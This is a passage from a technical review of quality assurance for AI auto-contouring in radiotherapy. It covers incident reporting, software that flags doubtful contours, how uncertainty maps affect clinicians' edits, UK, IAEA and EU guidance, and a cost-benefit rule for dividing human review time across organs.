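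Errors that reviewers catch may be recorded even less often. A radiographer who sees that the software has drawn a femoral head outside the body will delete the contour without reporting it, since correcting drafts is part of her job. If she reports such errors as near misses but later becomes less watchful, she will report fewer of them, and the department will appear safer. Reports can also rise, either because the software has deteriorated or because the department has started encouraging people to report.

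Staff may also record a "wrong contour" in an incident report and name the person who approved it without mentioning that software drew it. Manufacturers generally sell contouring software as a way to produce drafts for clinicians to review, so a poor contour of one patient's oesophagus may look like a user's mistake. A fault that swaps left and right labels in every patient is easier to reproduce and to recognise as a malfunction. Consistent faults are therefore probably more likely to lead to a recall than rare errors in unusual patients.

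A department can also find faults through an editing audit and report them to the manufacturer, as the London department did with the incomplete oesophagus contours. It could do so because it had kept the original drafts. An incident report should include the unedited draft too, along with the software version and the stage at which somebody noticed the problem. Without the draft, an investigator cannot tell whether the software made the error or a person introduced it while editing.

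## Tests of software that decides which contours need human review

Most automated contours that clinicians review are already good enough, but it is hard to tell which ones are not. Several research groups have built software that checks each contour and flags the doubtful ones before anyone approves them. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* distinguishes these case-by-case checks from routine monitoring, such as editing audits. A department could use the flags as an aid while staff still review every contour, or it could adopt selective review, in which the software passes some contours and staff review only the rest. The checks tested so far catch most of the large errors that researchers introduce on purpose, but they often raise many false alarms. There is much less evidence on how well they catch real clinical errors, or on how clinicians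 respond to a flag.

### Five ways to flag a doubtful contour

The methods compare the contour with different things, so they miss different errors.

| Method | Input | Output | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second tool | Scan and contour | Similarity to the contour that another tool draws | Errors that both tools make |
| Past patients | Shape, volume and position of the contour | Distance from the usual range | A small error that leaves the shape typical |
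| Network uncertainty | The network's probabilities for each voxel | A map of doubtful voxels, or one score per contour | Wrong labels with high probabilities |
| Reconstruction | Scan and contour | Difference from a reconstructed, normal-looking version | Errors that make the contour look more typical |
| Dose prediction | Scan, target and contour | Predicted dose, and how far it shifts if the border moves | Cases in which the dose prediction is wrong |

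### Sensitivity, false alarms and coverage

Sensitivity is the share of unacceptable contours that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable contours it flags. Coverage is the share of all contours it passes without review.

Suppose a check with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% examines 1,000 contours, 50 of which contain a serious error.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
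|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The software passes 860 of the 1,000 contours without review (86% coverage), and 5 of those (0.6%) are wrong. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors they look at, reviewing all 1,000 contours would let through 10 of the 50 errors. Selective review would let through 14, made up of the 5 in passed contours and 9 of the 45 in flagged ones. To match full review, reviewers could miss no more than 5 of the 45 flagged errors (11%), which they might manage if they spent some of the saved time on the flagged contours.

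When contouring software makes fewer serious errors, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 contours contain a serious error, the same check flags 9 of them along with 99 acceptable contours. Only one flag in 12 is then correct, and staff may start to dismiss the flags.

### Comparison with a second tool or with past patients

In *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, Rhee, Anakwenze Akinfenwa and colleagues (2022) used one deep-learning tool to check another on CT scans of patients with cervical cancer, 49 from their own hospital in Texas and 38 from South Africa. Because the tool being checked rarely failed, residents also drew acceptable and deliberately unacceptable contours on the Texas scans. The researchers then looked for the similarity score that best separated acceptable contours from unacceptable ones.

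Surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm worked best. With a 2 mm tolerance and the threshold set for the highest overall accuracy, the check caught 79% of unacceptable bladder contours and 86% of unacceptable rectum contours, with about 3% false alarms for each. When the researchers set the check to flag contours more readily, so that it caught at least 95% of unacceptable ones, false alarms rose to 28% for both the bladder and rectum, but only from 1% to 3% for the kidneys.

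These results are probably too optimistic because the second tool's developers had trained it on the 49 Texan scans, so it drew all of them acceptably and caused few false alarms. Rhee and colleagues acknowledge this. They also suggest a surface Dice of 0.54 as a starting threshold for many organs. At that threshold, a contour could pass even if nearly half of its surface lay more than 2 mm from the second tool's. With a 2 mm tolerance, a spinal cord contour that was 1 to 2 mm too narrow everywhere would score a perfect 1.

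The method assumes that two tools seldom fail in the same way. In this study, the developers trained them on separate data but to the same guideline. Even tools from different companies can share a weakness. For example, Limbus and Radformation both missed part of the stomach in patients who had swallowed barium. If the second tool repeats 10 of the 50 errors in the example above, comparing the contours will reveal at most 40, whatever the threshold.

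The planning software in the ARCHERY trial uses the same principle. According to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access*, the software's verification models use either a different network design or a different algorithm. A different design offers limited protection against shared errors if both networks were trained on similar patients. The software has only one method for contouring target volumes, so there is no second contour to compare.

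A check against past patients needs no second tool. Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, built one from the carefully corrected contours of 490 head and neck patients, covering 42 organs. For each organ, the software measures features such as volume, position relative to the brainstem, and brightness on the scan. One version combines them into a Mahalanobis distance D:

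D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

x lists the contour's features, μ lists their averages in past patients, and Σ describes how the features vary together. A contour with ordinary length and volume can therefore still get a high score if few patients have that combination. Separate tests count disconnected pieces and measure the gaps and overlaps between neighbouring organs.

On the test set, this version caught 33 of the 37 simulated errors (89%), with a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. At that rate, the software would flag about four contours in a patient whose 42 contours were all good. It would probably flag more in patients with unusual anatomy, although the 490 included some who had had surgery. Small errors are harder to catch, partly because Brooks and colleagues widened the allowed distances between organs by 2 mm so that the software would ignore errors too small to matter clinically, though 2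 mm can matter beside a target.

### Uncertainty maps and limited review time

A learned tool calculates a probability that each voxel belongs to the organ, and software can turn these probabilities into a map of doubtful areas. A common measure is entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when the probability p is 0.5, and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case* proposes reducing the entropy map to one number per patient and sending the patient's throat tumour contour to an expert only if that number exceeds a threshold.

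Brioso, Mondo and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*, instead rank the voxels within each scan, so that a reviewer with little time can start with the most uncertain ones. They tested this on a target volume made up of the lymph nodes and spleen in patients due to have a transplant for blood cancer. Each scan has hundreds of slices, so checking every slice closely is unrealistic. The researchers randomly split the 45 patients four times, each time using 40 for training and 5 for testing.

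The study compared 12 ways to calculate uncertainty. The simplest uses one network. Another, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by 3 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. A more elaborate one also averages five copies of the network, saved at different points in training, and runs them on slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copies of the scan. The table shows how much of the tissue that the software wrongly left out was in the flagged voxels.

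| Share of the scan flagged | One network | One network, rescaled | Five copies, rescaled, with altered scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69% | 72% | 76% |
| 1% | 72% | 88% | 92% |
| 2% | 72% | 97% | 98% |
| 5% | 73% | 98% | Over 99% |

The first column shows that flagging ten times as many voxels on the uncertainty maps found hardly any more of the tissue the software had missed, apparently because the network had given about a quarter of that tissue a probability so close to 0 that the entropy was also 0. Rescaling probably helped by separating voxels that had been tied at zero, since it does not change the order of voxels with different scores. Tissue that the software had wrongly included was easier to find, and every method ranked 86% to 91% of it in the top 0.5% of voxels.

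The budgets are percentages of the whole scan, including the air around the patient, so they are larger than they sound. For a scan of average size, 0.5% is about 2 litres. The reported overlap scores imply that, with the most elaborate method, roughly a quarter of the voxels flagged at a 0.5% budget were segmentation errors, compared with 3% or 4% at a 5% budget.

No clinician used the maps in this study. Brioso and colleagues propose a blinded trial that would compare flagged voxels with clinicians' edits and measure correction time. The results are also weak evidence about organs at risk, which mostly have clearer borders than lymph node regions.

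### Reconstructing a normal contour

Dronne, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy*, trained networks on about 2,000 clinical contours of the brainstem and about 2,000 of the upper spinal cord. To check a new contour, their software adds noise by randomly switching voxels between "organ" and "not organ". The network then removes the noise, using the unaltered CT scan and what it learned from the training contours. A large difference between the reconstructed contour and the original suggests an error, and the location of the difference shows the reviewer where to look.

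The researchers compared this diffusion model with an older method, a variational autoencoder, which compresses the scan and contour together and rebuilds both. They altered the contours of 278 test patients and measured the distance between each contour and its reconstruction in the altered region. The scans had 2 mm voxels.

When the researchers removed the top two slices of the brainstem, this distance rose from an average of 0.08 to 1.11 voxels with the diffusion model. It did not rise significantly with the autoencoder. When they added one or two slices at the top instead, the distance fell, and neither method detected the change. Dronne and colleagues suggest that the original contours varied so much at this border that the extra slices brought some of them closer to the average. Both methods also missed one or two slices added to the top of the spinal cord contour.

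For organs at risk, leaving out tissue is usually the more dangerous error, so the brainstem result is encouraging. For the spinal cord, the researchers tested a wider contour but not a narrower one, and a contour that was too narrow was the problem in the Basel dose study. Even widening the contour raised the average distance only from 1.02 to 1.09 voxels, with a standard deviation of 0.26 after the change. A difference this small can be statistically significant across 278 patients and still be useless for deciding whether one patient's contour is wrong.

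Dronne and colleagues did not set a threshold for flagging a contour, so their study gives no sensitivity, false-alarm rate or coverage. All the errors were simulated. The diffusion model took about 18 seconds per organ, compared with half a second for the autoencoder. This delay would matter mainly in adaptive treatment, where the patient waits on the couch.

### Predicting the effect on dose

The checks described so far can flag an error that would not change the treatment. In *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review*, Poel, Kamath and colleagues (2025) combined a second contouring network with one that predicts the dose distribution before a plan exists. Their software enlarges and shrinks each contour and measures how much the predicted dose inside it changes. It gives points for a large change, for a dose near the organ's limit and for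 poor agreement with the second network, and flags the contour if the total reaches three.

The researchers tested the software on 507 contours of brain organs from 30 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They altered expert contours by hand to imitate realistic errors, made new treatment plans with the altered contours and used the results to classify 180 contours as critical. The software flagged 173 of these, a sensitivity of 96%. It also flagged 144 of the other 327, a false-alarm rate of 44%.

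Coverage was therefore 37%, and 7 of the 190 passed contours (3.7%) were critical. These seven included an optic nerve, a cochlea and two pituitary glands. Some of the 144 false alarms may still have been worth reviewing, because the software can flag an accurate contour when the organ's dose is near its limit.

Poel and colleagues describe an unflagged contour as "safe to ignore", although they also say the tool should assist rather than replace clinicians. The evidence better supports the second statement. All the patients came from one hospital, and the dose network was trained on glioblastoma plans that used one treatment technique. It could not handle overlapping organs, which made its predictions for the lens and retina unreliable. Its 90 training cases included 50 also used to train the contouring network, so the two checks are less independent than they appear.

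### How empty contours passed as low risk

A department deciding whether selective review is worthwhile would look first at its coverage. In *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that empty contours accounted for most of the coverage in one archive.

The archive, from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, held 3,968 records of head and neck contours. It covered 992 pairs of one case and one organ that a clinician had contoured. Each pair had four records, which held the network's contours after 50, 500, 950 and 1,000 rounds of training. In 1,167 records (29%), the network had not labelled any voxels as the organ.

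Two software modules screened the contours, one passing 1,524 records (38.4%) and the other 1,534 (38.7%). Both passed all 1,167 empty contours, which made up about 76% of the records each module passed.

The fault began with the labels that defined an error. One rule compared the dose inside the automated contour with the dose inside the clinician's, and marked an error if they differed by more than 20%:

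|d(automated) − d(clinician)| / |d(clinician)| > 0.2

If the clinician's contour receives a mean of 50 Gy and the automated one 35 Gy, the relative difference is 0.3 and the rule marks an error. An empty contour encloses no tissue, so it has no mean dose to compare, and the rule treated the missing result as no error. A second rule combined up to 40 measurements into a score and marked an error if the score was high enough, but it also marked no error when it could not calculate a score. "No error" could therefore mean either that the two contours matched or that there was nothing to compare. Software trained to predict such labels can learn to treat missing measurements as a sign of low risk.

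Sensitivity, the usual measure of safety, did not reveal the problem because the archive's labels did not count the 1,167 empty contours as errors. By those labels, the first module sent 961 of 964 errors to review, a sensitivity of 99.7%. If the empty contours also count as errors, which seems reasonable because clinicians had drawn all of those organs, its sensitivity was 45% (961 of 2,131).

Moon and colleagues then applied a rule that sent every empty contour to review. Coverage fell from 38.4% to 9.0% for the first module and from 38.7% to 9.3% for the second. Excluding empty contours from both the passed contours and the total would have given the first module a coverage of 12.7%. Excluding only the four structures that most often lacked measurements would have given 18.8%, but more than a third of the passed contours would still have been empty. The same module's reported coverage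 could therefore be 38%, 19%, 13% or 9%, depending on which contours are counted and how.

The researchers also ran a controlled test on OpenKBP, a public set of head and neck cases. They made 5,981 contours for 100 test patients by shifting, shrinking, enlarging, cutting or emptying the reference contours, or leaving them unchanged. New routing software ranked errors above acceptable contours fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.833, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it passed all 544 contours that lacked the measurements it needed, and all of them were empty. Sending them to review lowered the share of contours passed without review from 26.4% to 17.3% and changed no other decision.

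A stricter risk threshold could not have fixed this. The empty contours had the lowest risk scores, so in the validation data any threshold strict enough to stop all of them would have passed nothing. The software also passed non-empty contours without dose evidence that they were acceptable. When the researchers hid the dose measurements for 218 correct, non-empty contours, it still passed 133 (61%).

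Training the software only on contours with complete measurements also stopped empty contours from passing. But that result depended on how the researchers filled in missing values, and the software caught fewer errors in organs it had not been trained on. An explicit rule that sends any contour with missing measurements to a person is simpler and easier to test.

The archive does not show how often contouring software fails in clinical use, because it includes each case and organ four times and some of the contours come from a network so early in training that no clinic would use it. The labels came from formulas, and no clinician judged whether the errors mattered. Moon and colleagues did not inspect the original contours again, so they could not explain why so many were empty.

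Commercial tools sometimes return empty contours, as MVision's did for one submandibular gland in the Hungarian comparison. An empty contour can be correct if surgeons have removed the organ. Software can detect an empty contour by counting its voxels, but someone has to find out why it is empty.

### How uncertainty maps change clinicians' edits

*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing clinicians a model's uncertainty affects how they correct its contours. Four experienced oncologists in Lund, Sweden, corrected automated contours of the prostate target and the rectum on MRI scans of 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same automated contours again with a coloured map that showed how much ten versions of the network disagreed at each voxel.

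For the prostate, the map had its largest effect in areas of low uncertainty, where the oncologists edited half as many voxels as before. The researchers had expected it to draw attention to uncertain areas. The rectum showed no clear trend. Three oncologists timed their work and saved a median of 0.7 to 2 minutes per patient, or 14% to 33%. The fourth only estimated the time and gave the same figure both times.

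The oncologists may have edited less because the lack of a warning made them less careful, or because the map persuaded them to skip unnecessary touch-ups. The second explanation is plausible because the drafts were already close to the oncologists' first corrections, with median Dice scores of 0.97 to 0.99. The study had no independent reference contour with which to distinguish the two explanations. The oncologists also always worked without the map first, so fatigue or familiarity with the cases might also have reduced editing.

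In one patient, an oncologist's first corrected prostate contour had a Dice score of 0.91 against the draft, and the second scored 0.98. In another, an oncologist's second rectum contour extended into a highly uncertain area that the first had left out. Without a reference, it is unclear which version was better in either patient. The oncologist who said the map was not helpful also changed their ratings the most between the two rounds, so clinicians' opinions of a display may be a poor guide to how much it affects them.

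One of the oncologists worried that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas of the uncertainty map. Researchers could test this by inserting errors where the map shows little uncertainty and counting how many each clinician finds with and without the map.

Extra information on the screen does not always help reviewers. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, a small study of automated planning, researchers included the margin around the target in the structure's name. Reviewers were no better at noticing wrong margins, and they often flagged plans that had no error. Checking margins is different from checking contours, but the result is still a reason to test warnings on users before relying on them.

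The harm complacency could do depends on the check's sensitivity. In the earlier example, staff who reviewed all 1,000 contours missed 10 of the 50 errors. Suppose the department adds flags as an aid, but staff gradually stop looking at unflagged contours. If the check flags 90% of the errors, 14 will get through, as under selective review. If it flags only 60% of real errors, because they are subtler than the planted ones, all 20 unflagged errors and 6 of the 30 flagged ones will get through, for a total of 26. That is more than twice the number missed before the department introduced the software.

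## Review protocols and how they match effort to risk

The Royal College of Radiologists asks that a person check every automated contour on every slice, in three planes, and that reviewers prioritise targets and the organs near them. Few departments have time to do both in full, and the published guidance mostly leaves it to the clinic to decide how to divide the review time.

### Guidance for each stage of use

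In Britain, the two main documents are the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance of November 2024 and NICE's *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023). The NICE document is part of an early value assessment (HTE11), a procedure that lets the health service use promising products while hospitals collect more evidence. The College's working group has since published its recommendations in a journal as *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026).

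The European and American societies, ESTRO and the AAPM, issued *A Joint Estro and Aapm Guideline for Development, Clinical Validation and Reporting* (Hurkmans, Bibault and Brock, 2024). Its 19 statements, each graded "recommended" or "highly recommended", cover AI throughout radiotherapy, from contouring to predicting outcomes. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy*, the guideline emphasises access to models, transparency and standard reporting. That emphasis should help a clinic judge the evidence behind a product more than it helps a radiographer check a contour.

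The newest document is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026), written for medical physicists. It covers every kind of AI that works on medical images, and ESTRO and the AAPM have endorsed it. ASTROnews (2026) reports that the American Society for Radiation Oncology has asked a task force for practical recommendations on commissioning, quality assurance and monitoring.

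The College and the IAEA go through the stages in most detail.

| Stage | Royal College of Radiologists | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | Ask what scans the developers used for training, and compare them with local patients and protocols | Establish what the clinic needs, then compare products |
| Commissioning | Ideally at least 20 local cases per clinical protocol, some with unusual anatomy | The manufacturer's test data first, then local data from every scanner, patient group and type of user |
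| Review of each patient | Every contour, slice by slice in three planes, with targets and nearby organs first | Checks on individual cases, such as flags for contours that may be wrong |
| Staff training | Anatomy, manual contouring and the tool's known errors | Practice on simulated cases with known errors, a proficiency test and a register of trained users |
| Monitoring | A test on stored scans at least once a year | Scheduled tests, including how much staff correct the contours |
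| After an update | A new version number and a proportionate evaluation | New acceptance tests, and recommissioning after major changes |

For the first stage, *AID-RT* offers a standard form called a model card. Developers use it to record how they trained and evaluated a model, so clinics can compare the scope and limits of different products.

For commissioning, the College distinguishes errors that affect most patients from failures in individual patients. Testing a tool on 20 cases will show if it always draws the oesophagus too short, but there is only about a one in three chance that those cases will include a failure that affects one patient in 50.

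The IAEA sets no fixed number of test cases, but says that a year of past cases may be suitable for some systems. A clinic with 150 suitable patients a year would have a 95% chance of seeing the same failure at least once, though somebody would have to inspect all 150 sets of contours. The clinic should keep the test scans separate from any it used to customise the software, because a tool will look better on scans used to tune it. A speaker at ESTRO's 2026 congress argued that clinics should not commission AI tools on aggregate scores alone.

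The clinic then records the software's scope of use, listing the organs, scan protocols, dose schedules and patient groups for which staff may and may not use it. The College's examples of possible exclusions include artificial hips, pacemakers and earlier surgery. Staff contour excluded patients by hand, so the department has sorted its patients by risk before anyone reviews a contour.

The yearly test uses scans for which the clinic already knows how the software performed, so it can reveal whether the software has changed. This may happen without a new version, since the College warns that new hardware or a different amount of memory can alter a model's output. The test can reveal changes in the patient population only if staff keep adding recent cases, and it does not assess the reviewers. To monitor reviewers, the IAEA suggests tracking how much users interact with the software, because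 a decline may point to complacency, although the audits described earlier show that a decline can have many harmless explanations. The IAEA also warns that an automatic monitoring program may stop working without anyone noticing, so physicists should regularly give it data that ought to set off an alarm.

The College and the IAEA agree on local testing, on training that covers the tool's failures, and on retesting when the software or the scanner changes. They differ mainly in focus, with the College explaining how to inspect a contour and the IAEA how to manage a system. Both leave numerical thresholds to the clinic. The IAEA tells the physicist to decide how large a deviation should trigger action, and the College notes that experts have not agreed on acceptable values for any geometric score. The College also wants dedicated review time in job plans but does not say how many minutes an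 organ or a patient needs.

### Responsibility and device rules

The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 allow a British department to let a radiographer or dosimetrist approve contours, and contouring software does not change anyone's role under them. The College's wording could still cause confusion, because it holds whoever approves a contour ultimately responsible in one place and the clinical oncologist in another. If a radiographer approves the parotids and an oncologist signs off the whole set, each might think the other has taken responsibility for the parotids. The College tells departments to be clear about who takes overall responsibility, and it is probably best to settle this in writing for each organ.

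Mackay and colleagues describe clinicians as operators of a medical device who need to understand its risks. The IAEA states that its publication does not deal with legal responsibility.

Device law mostly regulates manufacturers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears contouring software for a use that the manufacturer describes, usually as producing a draft for a trained professional to review and edit. The clearance does not prescribe how a hospital should review and edit that draft. Professional standards fill some of this gap. The *ACR–AAPM Technical Standard for External-Beam Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* makes a qualified medical physicist responsible for overseeing the commissioning and continued use of planning processes.

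British hospitals need products with a CE or UKCA mark, which shows that a device meets European or British requirements. In September 2023, NICE approved nine products on condition that a health professional reviews the contours before clinical use. The products it considered ranged from device class I, the lowest-risk class, to class IIb, although they all did much the same job. NICE left out adaptive radiotherapy, where reviewers have the least time. The outcomes it lists for study include contouring time, edits and consistency, but not errors that reviewers overlook.

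Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on that output too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is required from class IIa upwards.

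Article 14 does not bind contouring software yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law, so the arrangement could change again. Article 14 sets no test for automation bias and no minimum review time.

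### Review procedures and the evidence for them

The College describes the patient-by-patient check most fully. The reviewer checks one organ at a time in axial (crosswise), sagittal (front-to-back) and coronal (side-to-side) views. An outline missing from one slice is easy to overlook while scrolling from head to foot, because it disappears only for a moment, but the gap shows as a notch in a side view. The reviewer also needs the right brightness setting for the organ, or may mistake gas inside the bowel for the fat around it.

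Following this literally takes a long time. With 20 organs, three planes and an average of 30 views per organ in each plane, the reviewer must look at 1,800 images. At half a second each, that takes 15 minutes before any editing, which is about the total time clinicians spent on a head and neck patient with OSAIRIS. None of the editing experiments described earlier compared reviewers using one plane with reviewers using three, so the argument for the extra views is based on geometry. A study with planted errors could measure how many more errors reviewers find with the extra views.

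Checklists have some evidence behind them. The College cites research in which checklists and standard procedures reduced automation bias and improved safety. They also document that somebody did a review, although a tick beside "oesophagus checked" takes a second whether or not the reviewer looked. Questions that require an observation are harder to answer without looking. A department could draw some from the College's list of common errors:

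- At which vertebra does the oesophagus contour end?
- Do the brainstem and spinal cord contours meet without a gap or an overlap?
- Does the oesophagus contour include any of the windpipe?
- Has surgery removed or altered any organ in this set?
- Does any contour have a hole, a missing slice or a detached piece?

The College also suggests an independent review by a second person. The value of this review depends on what the reviewer sees first. In Beijing, senior review and group discussion did not stop the organ contours from moving towards the software's drafts. A reviewer who starts with an already edited draft will probably accept some of its errors. Her review would be more independent if she marked a doubtful border, such as the top of the rectum, before displaying the contour.

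In many departments, colleagues check each other's contours at peer review meetings. The College encourages them to include automated contours of organs at risk as well as targets, and to discuss the software's poor results routinely, especially after an update. The Beijing result applies here too, since a group can anchor on the same draft as easily as two people can. If colleagues find an error after planning, the planner may have to start again, and the College lists such replans among the ways a department can lose the time that automation saved. Staff should also bring the unedited drafts, because reviewers who see only corrected contours cannot tell where the software fails.

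The College says clinicians may need to contour some cases by hand to stay in practice. It wants every department to keep a fully manual pathway in case the software fails or a clinical trial forbids it. The IAEA similarly recommends training for periods when the system is down. The surveys described earlier recorded only opinions about lost skill, so it is unclear how much practice clinicians need. Manual practice can also provide blind contours for the department's audit if one clinician draws a patient's organs without seeing the automated draft while a colleague reviews the draft as usual. Ten clinicians who each did this once a month would produce 120 sets of blind contours a year.

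Closer review near the target has the best support, because dose studies such as the one in Leeds have measured how much more a contouring error matters where the dose gradient is steep. The College advises particular care in stereotactic treatment, which delivers high doses in very few sessions and requires millimetre accuracy. Daily imaging also lets clinics use narrower margins around the target, which give less protection against contouring errors.

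A reviewer checking contours before planning has no dose distribution to guide her. She can use distance from the target, but only if someone has already drawn the target. Once the plan exists, a physicist can display the dose over the contours and recheck any border where a steep dose gradient crosses an organ close to its dose limit. This second check might take a minute or two, and it could catch steep gradients that fixed beams put far from the target.

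Both the College and the IAEA suggest training staff on faulty contours. If a department records which faults each person finds, it can also use the training to measure how well its reviewers detect errors.

### A rule for dividing review time

A department can estimate what a minute of review is worth from four quantities:

benefit per minute = p × c × H / t

Here p is the chance that the contour contains an error relevant to treatment, c is the chance that review corrects it, H is the harm the error would do, and t is the time the review takes in minutes. Harm has no natural unit, so this example gives an error in a lung far from the target a harm of 1 and scores other errors against it. All the values are illustrative. For the distant lung,

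0.02 × 0.50 × 1 / 1 = 0.01

and for an optic chiasm beside the tumour,

0.10 × 0.50 × 20 / 2 = 0.5

A minute spent reviewing the chiasm is therefore worth 50 times as much as a minute spent on the lung. The exact inputs hardly affect the ranking. If the chiasm's error rate were only 5% and its harm score only 5, the result would be about 0.06, still six times the lung's.

| Contour | Chance of relevant error | Chance of correction | Harm | Minutes | Benefit per minute |
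|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung far from the target | 2% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Femoral head, natural hip | 1% | 80% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Parotid beside the target | 10% | 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Femoral head, metal hip | 40% | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Optic chiasm beside the tumour | 10% | 50% | 20 | 2 | 0.5 |

The earlier ranking of organs by stakes is only a starting point. A metal hip, for example, moves the femoral head from near the bottom of the table to near the top. A protocol therefore also needs triggers for unusual patients. Most of these triggers, such as metal, earlier surgery, swallowed contrast or an unusual position on the couch, are in the notes or visible on the scan.

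The rule averages over the whole review, but reviewers usually find more in the first seconds than in the last. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the chiasm's relevant errors in one minute, 50% in two and 53% in three. The first minute is then worth 0.8, the second 0.2 and the third 0.06. If a ten-second scroll through the lung is enough to correct 40% of its relevant errors, because most are gross, that scroll is worth about 0.05 per minute, nearly as much as the third minute on the chiasm. The other 50 seconds of the lung's minute are worth about 0.002 per minute. On these figures, the reviewer should glance at every lung and go through it slice by slice only if something looks wrong.

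Two refinements bring the rule closer to practice. Reviewers often correct an error only partly, so c should be the average share of the harm that review removes. And some edits make a good contour worse, as the London audit found in a few cases. If w is the chance that a reviewer spoils a good contour and h is the harm that does, then

net benefit per minute = [p × c × H − (1 − p) × w × h] / t

If the reviewer makes 2% of good chiasm contours worse, with a harm of 20 each, the benefit of review falls from 0.5 to 0.32 per minute. A department that sees such a drop should improve its training before adding review time.

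Each term needs its own local data.

| Term | Where to get it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a relevant error | Blind contours for a sample of patients, with the dose inside them | Counting the contours that staff edited |
| Chance of correction | Errors planted in test cases | Assuming that a reviewer who looks will correct the error fully |
| Harm | Oncologists' scores, adjusted for the planned dose and the limit | Giving an organ one score wherever the target lies |
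| Minutes | Time stamps for each organ, including those left unedited | Timing only the edits |

Published contouring times are a poor substitute for records of how long reviewers spend on each organ. The Society of Radiographers' *AI auto contouring in radiotherapy* cites a study in which outlining took six minutes with software and three hours by hand. These are totals for a whole patient, so they don't show how long a reviewer looked at the optic chiasm, or whether the reviewer looked at the lung contour at all.

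Most departments will have only rough estimates of their error rates for years. If an expert finds two relevant errors in 20 blind contours, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. Such data can support only about three or four broad categories. The clinic can start with published error rates and adjust them as its own cases build up.

### Equal review or tiers

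The best reason to review every contour equally is that gross failures can occur anywhere. Software has missed part of a stomach because the patient had swallowed barium, and has swapped the left and right femoral heads. Ranking the organs would not have predicted either error. *Automation and artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning*, a commentary on the work of radiation therapists, advises against letting AI replace all human checks, partly because a model may be used on cases outside its scope.

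But gross failures are also the quickest to see, so a short look at every contour should find most of them. Equal time is a poor way to look for them if it leaves too little for the difficult borders. Take a patient with one chiasm beside the tumour, three low-risk contours like the distant lung, and four minutes for review. With a minute each, the reviewer averts

0.10 × 0.40 × 20 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.83

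units of expected harm. If she gives each low-risk contour ten seconds and the chiasm the remaining three and a half minutes, she averts at least

0.10 × 0.53 × 20 + 3 × 0.02 × 0.40 × 1 ≈ 1.08

which is 30% more in the same time. The gain depends on the assumption that ten seconds are enough for gross errors. A bite missing from the edge of a large organ could escape such a short look, and the College names rare, local failures as the hardest to detect.

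A uniform rule is also simpler, because staff can learn "check every slice" in a minute and remember it at the end of a long clinic. Tiers need somebody to sort the contours, and a contour in the wrong tier may go unnoticed for years. Software can also missort contours, as when modules passed every empty contour as low risk. Over months, reviewers might also stop checking the contours that need only a short look. These are good reasons to have few tiers, print them for each treatment site, and let any reviewer move a contour to a stricter tier but not a looser one. They are weaker reasons for a uniform rule if staff don't follow it either, and in the Toulouse experiment physicians never went back to some of the slices that the tool had filled in.

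The legal argument is that whoever approves a contour is responsible for it, however low its tier. NICE and the College both expect a person to review every contour, so a British department that let software pass some of them unseen would not be following their guidance. Reviewers need not spend the same time on each contour, however. The College tells them to prioritise, to allow more time where the software is known to do badly, and to edit only where the change will affect the plan. Tiers can therefore vary the depth of review, as long as a person looks at every contour.

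Supporters of tiered review argue that reviewers have limited attention. The College describes review fatigue, in which users grow so familiar with a gradually worsening error that they stop reporting it. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, calls a contouring model unsafe if it saves time but hides missed targets. The College also wants reviewers to have more time. That would help, but a reviewer with 20 minutes instead of ten still has to choose what to check most closely.

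The other argument for tiers is that many edits make no important difference. Baroudi and colleagues report that 78% of studies comparing plans made with automated and manual contours found an insignificant or very small difference in dose. That percentage appears to represent only seven of nine studies, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Those studies also compared groups, which can hide a rare large change like the one in Basel. The idea still has support among researchers, and a session at ESTRO's 2024 congress addressed whether clinics could use the effect on dose to minimize manual corrections.

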